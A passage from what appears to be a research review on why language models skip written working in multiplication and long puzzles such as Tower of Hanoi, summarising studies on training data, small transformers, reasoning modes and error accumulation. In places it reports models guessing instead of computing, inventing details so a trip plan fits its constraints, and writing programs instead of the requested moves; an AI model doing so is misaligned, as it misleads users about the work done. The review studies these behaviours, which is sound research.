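In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied written steps using two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining data. For each of 80 questions, they estimated how much every document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's reply. They used influence functions, which approximate, without retraining the model, the effect of giving a document more or less weight in training. As a check, they removed highly ranked documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained.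 Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

Half of the questions asked for facts. The other half asked for short calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7 with the steps shown, the slope of a line, or the value of x in an equation. The two halves relied on documents in different ways:

- For facts, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). For calculations it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the sample.
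- A document that helped with one calculation tended to help with others of the same type that had different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task.
- Computer code was heavily over-represented among the most influential documents for calculations. For most of the slope questions, the top 100 or so documents included some that gave the procedure in code or mathematics.

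These results count against a simple version of the imitation explanation, in which a model can write out only calculations it has seen written out. The models seem to have learned a procedure from documents that explained or applied it, then used it on new numbers. A model could learn to write out the full working for a particular length of multiplication from shorter examples or from a program, even if such working were very rare in its corpus. Rarity could then explain why a model doesn't show its working by default, but not why it would be unable to.

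The study can't establish that either, since Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that the models already got at least 80% right, and the replies were only a few lines long. But researchers could use their method to study skipping directly. They would take a prompt that a model might answer with either a first row of working or just the product, and estimate which documents shift the odds between the two. If invoices and reports made the bare product more likely, while lessons and program logs made the row more likely, that would be direct evidence for the imitation explanation, which currently has none. The computation required is a serious obstacle. Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, which is why the 2024 study used a sample.

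### Text that shows its working

Developers choose what goes into a pretraining corpus, so it is not a random sample of human writing. FineMath, for example, is a collection of web pages selected for containing a lot of mathematical reasoning. Ruan and colleagues also list earlier projects that trained small models on textbooks and exercises written by other models. Material like this should contain more worked solutions than ordinary web pages do.

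Developers can also generate text from programs. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) calls this text procedural data, as distinct from synthetic data written by another model, and reports that particular kinds of it strongly improve particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a short stage of training on procedural data before the usual language, code or mathematics. This improved later training in several domains and at several model sizes.

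Neither paper shows what commercial developers put into their own training mixtures, so we don't know how much worked multiplication is in a current chatbot's pretraining data. The format of generated arithmetic matters as much as the quantity. A program can print a million long multiplications with every row, or with only the questions and answers. Training on the full versions would teach a model to write out the working by default, while the short versions would teach it to answer at once, far more consistently than human text does.

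This makes the phrase "learned from human writing" less exact than it sounds. If a model skips the rows despite being trained on millions of complete machine-written examples, rarity in the corpus is no longer a good explanation. As in the mixture over document types, the model might still treat those examples as a separate kind of document that an ordinary chat doesn't require, but that claim is weaker and more complicated than the original.

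### Counting worked multiplications

Nobody appears to have published a count, by number of digits, of the fully worked multiplications in a pretraining corpus. The nearest published evidence comes from the GPT-3 team, who, according to Razeghi and colleagues, pointed out that exact phrases such as "NUM1 + NUM2 =" were rare in the model's training data and argued that the model was probably not just remembering sums. This is little evidence of how often people write out the steps, because an equation followed by its answer doesn't show any.

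The count should be feasible on an open corpus such as the Pile, because a program can check multiplications for itself:

1. Search each passage of a few hundred words for two whole numbers and their exact product. For 4,738 and 2,956, the program would look for 14,005,528. Small numbers will produce many accidental matches (a page can easily contain 3, 4 and 12), but an eight-digit match is very unlikely to be chance.
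2. Calculate the rows that a person would write, and see which ones are there. In this case they are 28,428, 236,900, 4,264,200 and 9,476,000, or the same numbers without the final zeros, since many people shift the rows instead.
3. Label the passage as full working, partial working or a bare answer. A separate search for numbers close to the product, near words like "about" or "roughly", would find the estimates.
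4. Sort the results by number of digits and type of document, keep program output apart from human writing, and have people check a sample of each group.

The search would need to handle commas and spaces inside numbers and cover longer numbers than Razeghi and colleagues did. They counted only numbers with fewer than seven digits, but the product of two 4-digit numbers has seven or eight. The search should also run on the exact text the model was trained on, because a text-only model could not have learned from a worked example in a photograph or in a table that lost its numbers during processing.

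The hardest part is finding calculations where the text gives little more than the result. Karpathy's sentence that California has 53 times the population of Alaska gives neither population, so this search would miss it. Missing many such sentences would make written working look more common than it is. A low share of full working would therefore strongly support the premise, while a high share would be harder to interpret.

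Researchers could then give the same multiplications to a base model trained on that corpus and compare how often it shows its working at each length. The Dutch results suggest that the share of multiplications with written working in human text may rise with length before it falls. Few people write out 3 × 4, many write out 38 × 56, and hardly anyone writes out a product of 20-digit numbers. A model that accurately weighed the effort of writing against its benefit would also write nothing for 3 × 4 and stop showing its working beyond some length, so a similar curve would not establish imitation. The evidence would be stronger if the model's working peaked at the same number of digits as the corpus, and if the peak moved when researchers trained on a corpus with longer worked examples.

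## Training experiments on multiplication with and without written working

We need to know whether a model could have done the work before we attribute its skipping to habit. Some researchers investigate this by training small networks only on arithmetic and examining what the networks learn. Others test existing language models with and without written working.

### Why the middle digits are hard

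Each row of a written multiplication comes from one digit of the second number, but each digit of the answer comes from adding a column across the rows. If we number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at zero, then 4,738 has a₀ = 8 and a₃ = 4, and 2,956 has b₀ = 6 and b₃ = 2. Column k contains every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k. You add these products and the carry from column k − 1, write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest.

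| Column | Digit products | Sum | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8×6 | 48 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 8×5, 3×6 | 58 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8×9, 3×5, 7×6 | 129 | 135 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 8×2, 3×9, 7×5, 4×6 | 102 | 115 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 3×2, 7×9, 4×5 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7×2, 4×9 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4×2 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the written digits give 14,005,528. The final 8 depends on only one product of two digits, while the digit in column 3 depends on ten of the 16 products, four directly and six through the carry it receives. Carries must also be exact. If column 4 received a carry of 10 instead of 11, it would total 99 instead of 100, and the answer would be 13,995,528.

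The opening digits are easier because they can usually be found by rounding. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that language models do something like this internally, treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400. Rounding can fail when a small change to a number changes the first digit of the answer. For example, the square of the 20-digit number 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with a 9, but the square of the next whole number begins with a 1. For most numbers, though, there are shortcuts for the first and last digits of the answer but not for the middle digits.

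### A small network that learned to answer directly

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers. The networks had only two layers and started from scratch, so they had never processed any other text. They wrote each number backwards, starting with the last digit, so that every carry came before the digit that needed it. In the final test they all had to answer directly, but they had trained in different ways:

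| Training | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | under 1% |
| Written steps at first, then fewer and fewer | 100% |
| Questions and answers, with an added loss for column totals | 99% |

The network that trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned columns 0, 1 and 7, and later column 2, but never columns 3 to 6. Going through the data 60 times instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better one exists.

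They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, but this is not clear evidence that a large enough network can do without written working. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the model's developers as teaching it step by step.

The second kind of training starts with written working. For 12 × 34, the text gives 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30), then the running total of 408, and finally the answer. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. By then the network could do the deleted steps internally.

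Bai and colleagues partly worked out how the successful network multiplies. A transformer's attention heads let the calculation at one position in the text draw on information from earlier positions. In this network, each head in the first layer draws on one digit from each factor, which is enough to represent the product of those two digits. The network stores that product at the position being processed. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the products for that column from where they were stored. For column 2 in the table above, they would retrieve 8 × 9, 3 × 5 and 7 × 6, along with what the network needs for the carry.

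Several tests support this account. A simple linear formula could recover the column totals from the successful network's internal values much more accurately than from the failed network's. When the researchers changed single digits in the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer, they found that the failed network lacked some of the links between early digits and the middle of the answer. In the successful network, but not the failed one, the ten digits were arranged in a prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other.

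Bai and colleagues used the added loss to test their diagnosis. If the network failed because it lacked the column totals, training it to predict them should be enough. They attached a small predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and penalised errors in its estimates of the totals. The network reached 99% accuracy without training on any written steps. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer first, then those nearer the middle. They acknowledge that this fix works only for multiplication, but it shows that a two-layer network can multiply 4-digit numbers, even though training on questions and answers alone does not teach it to.

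The failed network had no human writing to imitate, yet its answers still had correct digits at both ends and wrong ones in the middle. We therefore don't need human habits to explain similar errors in a chatbot's answer. Like the shortcuts that Deng and colleagues described, this result doesn't explain why the chatbot answered directly instead of writing out the working.

### How an earlier network managed 15 digits

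Two years before, Ruoqi Shen and colleagues had already trained a network to give much longer products directly, in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. At the time, GPT-4 got only 5% of products of two 4-digit numbers right. Shen's network had 12 layers, about 124 million parameters and 300,000 training examples. What made the difference was the way the researchers wrote the numbers. They padded shorter numbers with zeros until all had the same length, and they reversed the product so that its last digit came first. With numbers of up to five digits, the results were:

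| Format of the training examples | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed product | 28% | 2% |
| Padding with zeros | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

When the researchers used both changes and trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the network was close to perfect up to 12 × 12 digits and got 84% of 15 × 15 products right. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 digits, the network again did poorly on larger numbers.

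The format can't explain why this network succeeded where Bai's failed, because Bai and colleagues also reversed the digits, and their numbers were all four digits long and needed no padding. A more likely explanation is that Shen and colleagues mixed short and long multiplications. After padding, 7 × 8 becomes 00007 × 00008, which looks like a long multiplication but has only one nonzero digit product. A network can learn to handle that product first and then add others, a few at a time. Bai's examples nearly always had all 16 digit products at once. Shen's network also trained on more examples and made many more passes through them, and neither study separates the effect of the extra training from that of the easy cases.

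Gambardella and colleagues' finding that last digits are hard is compatible with Bai's finding that a failed network learned the last digit almost immediately, because the models wrote the digits in different orders. Bai's network wrote the last digit first, while Llama 2 wrote it last, after several digits that were probably wrong. For 592 × 392, which is 232,064, two versions of Llama 2 produced the final 4 in only about 20% of samples. Their most common continuation was to end the answer a digit early, so part of the difficulty was losing track of the position in the answer. Llama 2's difficulty came from its training and the order of writing, since the last digit itself is easy to compute.

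Carries remain a problem even in simpler multiplications. Qiu and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply a 5-digit number by a single digit and again found that the models learned the end digits first. The attention heads covered three neighbouring digits at a time, too few for a case like 47,134 × 9, where each carry affects the next.

A transformer can therefore learn to give long products directly, but this requires unusual training data. Ordinary text contains few zero-padded numbers or reversed answers, so we should expect direct answers from a model trained mostly on it to fail after a few digits.

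### What written steps add

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the idea that multiplication is hard because its digits depend on others far away. It argues that these distant links come from the way the problem is arranged, since each step of the school method involves only two digits and a carry. This fits Bai's results, because the successful network also had to break the problem into pairs of digits. Written working breaks it up in the same way and lets the model read back the result of each step.

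GPT-4's old scores show how much even a little written working could have helped. The model got 99% of products right when it multiplied a 4-digit number by a single digit, but only 5% when it multiplied two 4-digit numbers. In long multiplication, it could have written just the four rows, without all 16 products of single digits. At 99% accuracy per row, all four would be right about 96% of the time, and the model would then only have to add them.

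Written steps help only if each step is small enough. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small networks to split each number into hundreds, tens and units, multiply every pair of parts and add up the results. For two 3-digit numbers, this meant adding nine terms in one step. The networks got the individual products right but failed at the sum, so their multiplication scores never rose above 8%. On division by a single digit, a different layout and more gradual training raised accuracy from 4% to 86.7%, but the networks scored zero on 4-digit numbers, which were longer than any in their training. So a model can be unable to carry out a procedure even when it writes down the steps.

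Large models gain a great deal from being able to reason before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares multiplication scores at different reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are:

| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
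| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

GPT-5 had one of the lowest scores without much reasoning and the highest with it, so its advantage did not come from better mental arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, perhaps because its working contained more mistakes or because it often reasoned about the problem without doing the working.

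### How slips accumulate

Even with small steps, a long procedure leaves little room for error. If slips are independent, the chance pⁿ of getting all n steps right changes sharply with small changes in p, the accuracy per step. For the 400 digit products of two 20-digit numbers, it is:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 400 are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 96% |

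Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to some level s:

H = ln s ÷ ln p

With s at one half, a model that is 99% accurate at each step can take about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can take about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore allows a procedure ten times as long. This matters for the cost judgement explanation because a prediction of failure on a 20-digit multiplication would be right for a model with 99% accuracy but badly wrong for a successor with 99.99%.

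Sinha and colleagues then tested whether slips are independent. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet when they had to answer directly, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors by turn 15.

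To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When it contained only correct totals, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers planted, the less accurate the next step became, and larger models were no less affected. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total don't explain the drop.

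Sinha and colleagues propose next-token prediction as the explanation, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. Gambardella's results fit this, because Llama 2 did better on the last digit when the preceding digits were correct, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them. Similarly, in the mixture over document types, one worked example makes further working more likely.

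A side result of the same study is more directly relevant to skipping. The researchers prompted ordinary chat models to write out their reasoning in each turn, then deleted that reasoning from the earlier turns and kept only the answers. The models stopped writing any reasoning, although they were able to and the prompt called for it. This is imitation of a conversation, so it doesn't prove that a scarcity of written working in a pretraining corpus has the same effect, but it is some of the best evidence that a model can drop its working because the text before it contains none.

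The reasoning versions of Qwen3, which learned to write long working through reinforcement learning, behaved differently. They kept reasoning in every turn even though their earlier reasoning was missing from the record, and planted errors no longer lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to produce the most likely continuation, or that the models benefited from treating each turn as a new problem.

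A final test measured the largest number of words, given all at once, that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, none managed more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one every 10,000 steps and complete 400 steps without an error about 96% of the time. The comparison is rough because multiplication also requires the model to keep its digits in the right columns, but 400 small steps should not be impossible for a model with this record.

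### Long arithmetic in 2026

Much of the difficulty in addition turned out to be keeping digits in the right columns. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two random numbers of equal length, from one digit to 100, and to "write just the answer". For every model that worked without code, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of the failures of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from shifting one number sideways before adding, or from carrying wrongly in a column that added up to exactly 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits and other lengths leave a short token at the end.

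The carrying errors roughly fitted a constant chance of error at each difficult column. This need not conflict with Sinha's results, because Bie and colleagues measured how far a model got before its first slip, not whether one slip makes the next more likely. Their prompt also discouraged visible working, so leaving it out doesn't count as skipping. Stronger models have since replaced all three models in the study.

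The effect of reasoning is even larger on some other long procedures. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, a study of whether models give in to pressure from users, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models solved each problem unaided. The problems included systems of linear equations with four, six or eight unknowns. The standard method takes about 36 multiplications and divisions for four unknowns and 232 for eight. GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of these systems with reasoning switched off and 99.4% at the maximum setting.

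In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum reasoning sometimes exceeded a limit of 64,000 tokens, mostly on the largest puzzles and on systems with eight unknowns. Length can therefore be a real obstacle, and looking for a shorter method to stay within the limit would have been reasonable.

Some tests that prevent current models from using written working don't include long numbers. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task frontier models can do without any chain of thought, but its mental arithmetic test uses numbers no higher than 50.

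Published results on long multiplication with reasoning have changed quickly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on numbers of up to eight digits, that smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and that every model failed at 15. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every answer right on an informal test called *LLM Mental Math*, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier answer key contained a rounded product, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong. The product may also appear in training text, because the digits of the two factors are in sequence.

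Newer models have gone much further. *Sketchpad* (2026) includes these scores, each out of 20 problems, for models at high reasoning settings:

| Model | 10-digit products | 15-digit products | 20-digit products | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
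| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

These scores measure written arithmetic only if the models had no calculator or code. Their failures on 1,000-digit sums suggest that they had neither, since a one-line program adds such numbers perfectly, although a model could still miscopy the result. A perfect score on only 20 problems is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Even at that rate, a model that did all 400 single-digit multiplications in a problem and never corrected itself would have to make fewer than one mistake per 2,500 or so.

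The open models at the bottom of the table got worse faster than they would have if their mistakes were independent. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right at 15 digits, which takes 225 digit products, would then get about 13 right at 20 digits. GLM-5.3 got two and gpt-oss-120b got three. Chance could account for some of the gap in such small samples, but both models show it. Early mistakes may have led to more mistakes, or the working may have reached an output limit, neither of which would be skipping. The models may also have skipped steps, much as some reasoning models write less when a puzzle becomes very long.

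### Ability and choice

If the best scores in the *Sketchpad* table do come from written arithmetic, lack of ability is a poor explanation for why the strongest current models skip the written procedure on numbers of up to 20 digits. Lack of ability is still a good explanation for some open models at that length, and for nearly any language model that has to answer directly.

It also looks unlikely that the strongest models skip written working because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the extra tokens. If direct answers are nearly always wrong and answers with written working are nearly always right, a model that guesses gives up a correct answer to save some tokens. There could still be other reasons to save tokens, such as a short output limit.

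The remaining explanations are imitation and goal-like reluctance, which accuracy scores cannot distinguish. A model that guesses because it imitates invoices, which contain only totals, gets the same score as one that guesses to avoid 400 steps. Scoring attempted problems separately, as Reynolds and McDonell recommended, would at least distinguish both kinds of guessing from failed attempts. If gpt-oss-120b were right in nearly every case where it wrote all the rows for a 20-digit product, its score of three out of 20 would mostly reflect problems where it skipped the working.

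## Tests on procedures of hundreds of steps

A puzzle whose answer is a list of moves is more informative than a multiplication problem, because a wrong product doesn't show where the calculation went wrong. With a list, a program can check each move and find the first illegal one. Researchers most often use Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves one disc at a time and may never place a disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the list but doesn't change the rule for choosing the next move.

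### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is the Apple study that O'Neil was responding to. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
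| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, with no actor near another agent unless their own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary chat model V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A solution didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

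Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles and almost none with nine. Models that reasoned at length did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens, and on large ones both kinds failed.

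The length of the reasoning is more relevant to whether the models skipped steps. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more before answering. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most replies were well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that tracked every move would have to write more for a larger puzzle. The prompt also required the complete list of moves whenever a model explored a possible solution in its reasoning, so a model that left the list out wasn't following the prompt.

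Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. They did not separate attempts that went wrong from attempts that the model abandoned. They also analysed only replies in the requested format, which included a sequence of moves. That filter should have removed plain refusals and replies that contained only a program, so the published scores can't show how common those were. Some replies seem to be missing, since 18.2% is not a possible share of exactly 25 attempts.

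The researchers also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They took this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. Goedecke (2025), in the blog post *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the models already know the Hanoi algorithm because it appears so often in training text. In reply to this kind of objection, Shojaee and colleagues pointed to Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and gave the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search, which tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. The model still has to do most of the work, so the test shows little about how well it follows fixed instructions for an unfamiliar puzzle.

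The imitation explanation doesn't predict an improvement here either, since someone who gives the algorithm on a web page has little reason to list every move as well.

### Output limits and early errors

Many critics argued that the answers were too long. The most widely shared version of this argument was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that it was meant as "obvious satire", and The Decoder reported Lawsen's admission that it was full of errors. The AI critic Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. A corrected version acknowledges that the first one miscounted the tokens per move and wrongly assumed that a model had to write out the whole list at every step of its reasoning. Malek, Ge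 and colleagues still noted in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) that some of the objections are legitimate.

At the corrected rate of ten tokens per move, the final list alone would take up this much of the 64,000-token limit:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
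| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assumed eight tokens per move, which also puts 13 discs just over the limit. They pointed out that the reasoning before the answer uses some of the allowance, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately difficult puzzles. That still leaves plenty of room for eight discs, so the limit can't explain a collapse at seven or eight. It does make success impossible from 13 discs upwards, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes from their results.

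Lawsen's corrected version accepts this and suggests that the models may stop early because they misjudge how much room they have for output. If so, they are wrong about the effort involved, which doesn't fit the explanation that they skip steps because they have judged that effort. The mistake about room could come from human text, from post-training or from experience with shorter output limits.

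Shojaee and colleagues replied to their critics that the first illegal move usually comes long before the end of the list. With eight discs it came around move 40 of 255 (elsewhere in the paper they put it near 50), and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. Random variation in the choice of tokens was not the main cause. When R1 always output its most probable next token, it failed at eight discs, although it sometimes succeeded at that size with random sampling.

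Early errors rule out the output limit as the direct cause of those failures. We would expect such errors both from a model that tries to follow the procedure and slips and from one that writes a plausible list without keeping track of the discs.

The puzzle's structure gives some reason to suspect that this happened. The shortest solution for eight discs begins with the 63-move solution for six. Shojaee and colleagues report that models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed roughly 100 moves, so we might expect most attempts at eight discs to get past move 63, but they typically failed around move 40. Similarly, the shortest solution for 12 discs begins with all 1,023 moves of the solution for ten, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs and failed before move 50 with 12.

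The opening moves were the same, so the model must have worked differently, or at least less reliably, on the bigger puzzle. It may have found the larger stack harder to track, or it may have stopped tracking the discs because the list of moves was so long. Both would produce the same pattern of errors, and only the text of the model's reasoning could show which had happened.

### Impossible puzzles and requests for programs

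Critics also found a mistake in the River Crossing test. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original paper counted every reply to those puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles. They note that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and that the models made their first illegal crossing as early as the fourth. An 11-step procedure is too short to be worth skipping, so a lack of ability explains these failures much better than it explains the failures with ten discs.

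Lawsen also asked for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reportedly did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gave no exact scores and ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could evidently state the rule, or recall one of the many published programs for it, but this doesn't show that they could apply the rule 32,767 times in writing.

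Shojaee and colleagues compare the demand that models be allowed to answer with a program to a student's complaint about doing integrals by hand in an exam when software could do them. The comparison works for a test of ability, but in a test of whether models skip steps, a model that writes a program when the prompt asked for the moves has skipped them.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If a model skips steps because the full answer is long, asking for fewer moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten discs, with ten trials at each size. Each prompt asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt continued from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs.

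This counts against any account in which the model fails at eight discs only because the reply would be so long. The test is imperfect, though, because a trial succeeded only if the model answered every prompt correctly, and starting from the middle of a solution may be harder than continuing a pattern that the model began itself.

The number of tokens per prompt also fell on the largest puzzles, even though every prompt asked for the same number of moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly recognised that it could not solve the whole puzzle. The length of the answer may therefore explain less of the drop in Apple's study than many critics assumed.

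In a variation, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They did worse, struggling from four discs onward, but their token use stayed high on large puzzles. In most trials they moved discs legally back and forth without making progress. If the model generally avoided effort on hard puzzles, its token use should have fallen here too. The copies may have continued because a conversation made up of moves makes another move the likely continuation, much as Sinha and colleagues' models stopped reasoning when the earlier turns contained none. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

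The researchers also repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences work. The model could therefore write out about 200 moves correctly in one puzzle and fail in another that required 255. The moves for 100 pairs may follow a simple repeating pattern, which would probably make them easier to get right, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to write long lists.

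### Tasks that become longer but not harder

Tower of Hanoi grows unusually fast. Malek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and Princeton, built tasks that grow more gradually, with more work at each level but no new kind of difficulty. They describe the larger versions as more tedious. Some of the scores were:

| Task | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
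| Count one word in a short paragraph | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Count six words in a longer paragraph | 95% | 35% | 40% |
| Evaluate a logic formula up to 4 levels deep | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Evaluate a logic formula up to 12 levels deep | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Plan a trip to 5 of 10 cities | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Plan a trip to 8 of 20 cities | 75% | 5% | 10% |

On the counting and travel tasks, a model got credit if any of its five attempts was right, so a single attempt would often have scored lower. The logic questions had four possible answers, so 35% is not much better than chance. OpenAI's o1 counted well at the sizes in the table but scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer passages.

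Malek and colleagues found several causes of failure in the replies. The models made small errors that added up, lost track of changing quantities and miscopied long names. They also made what the researchers call "educated guesses" instead of carrying out the computation. On logic questions they looked for quick ways to rule out answers, which worked only on small formulas. On travel problems they typically tried a few routes at random and declared the problem infeasible, or invented details that made a route fit the constraints.

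Guessing of this kind is close to skipping, but the prompts didn't require the models to write out the whole procedure before answering. Both reasoning and ordinary models guessed, but the main results don't break down the failures by cause, so we don't know how much of the decline came from guessing.

Another of their experiments shows that imitation can make a solution longer than it needs to be. The researchers took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, two chameleons of different colours both change to the third colour when they meet, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and proving that they can't takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple ones, so each can meet a yellow one and all become maroon. o1 got the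 altered version right, but it reworked the proof for the original instead of pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles and 59.8% of the altered ones. In 38 of its 97 solutions to the altered puzzles, it included material from the original puzzles. On a subset of 64, all the models did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting, such as football fans changing teams. The familiar wording evidently led the models to give a familiar solution. The same tendency would lead to a short answer for Tower of Hanoi, like those in typical blog posts.

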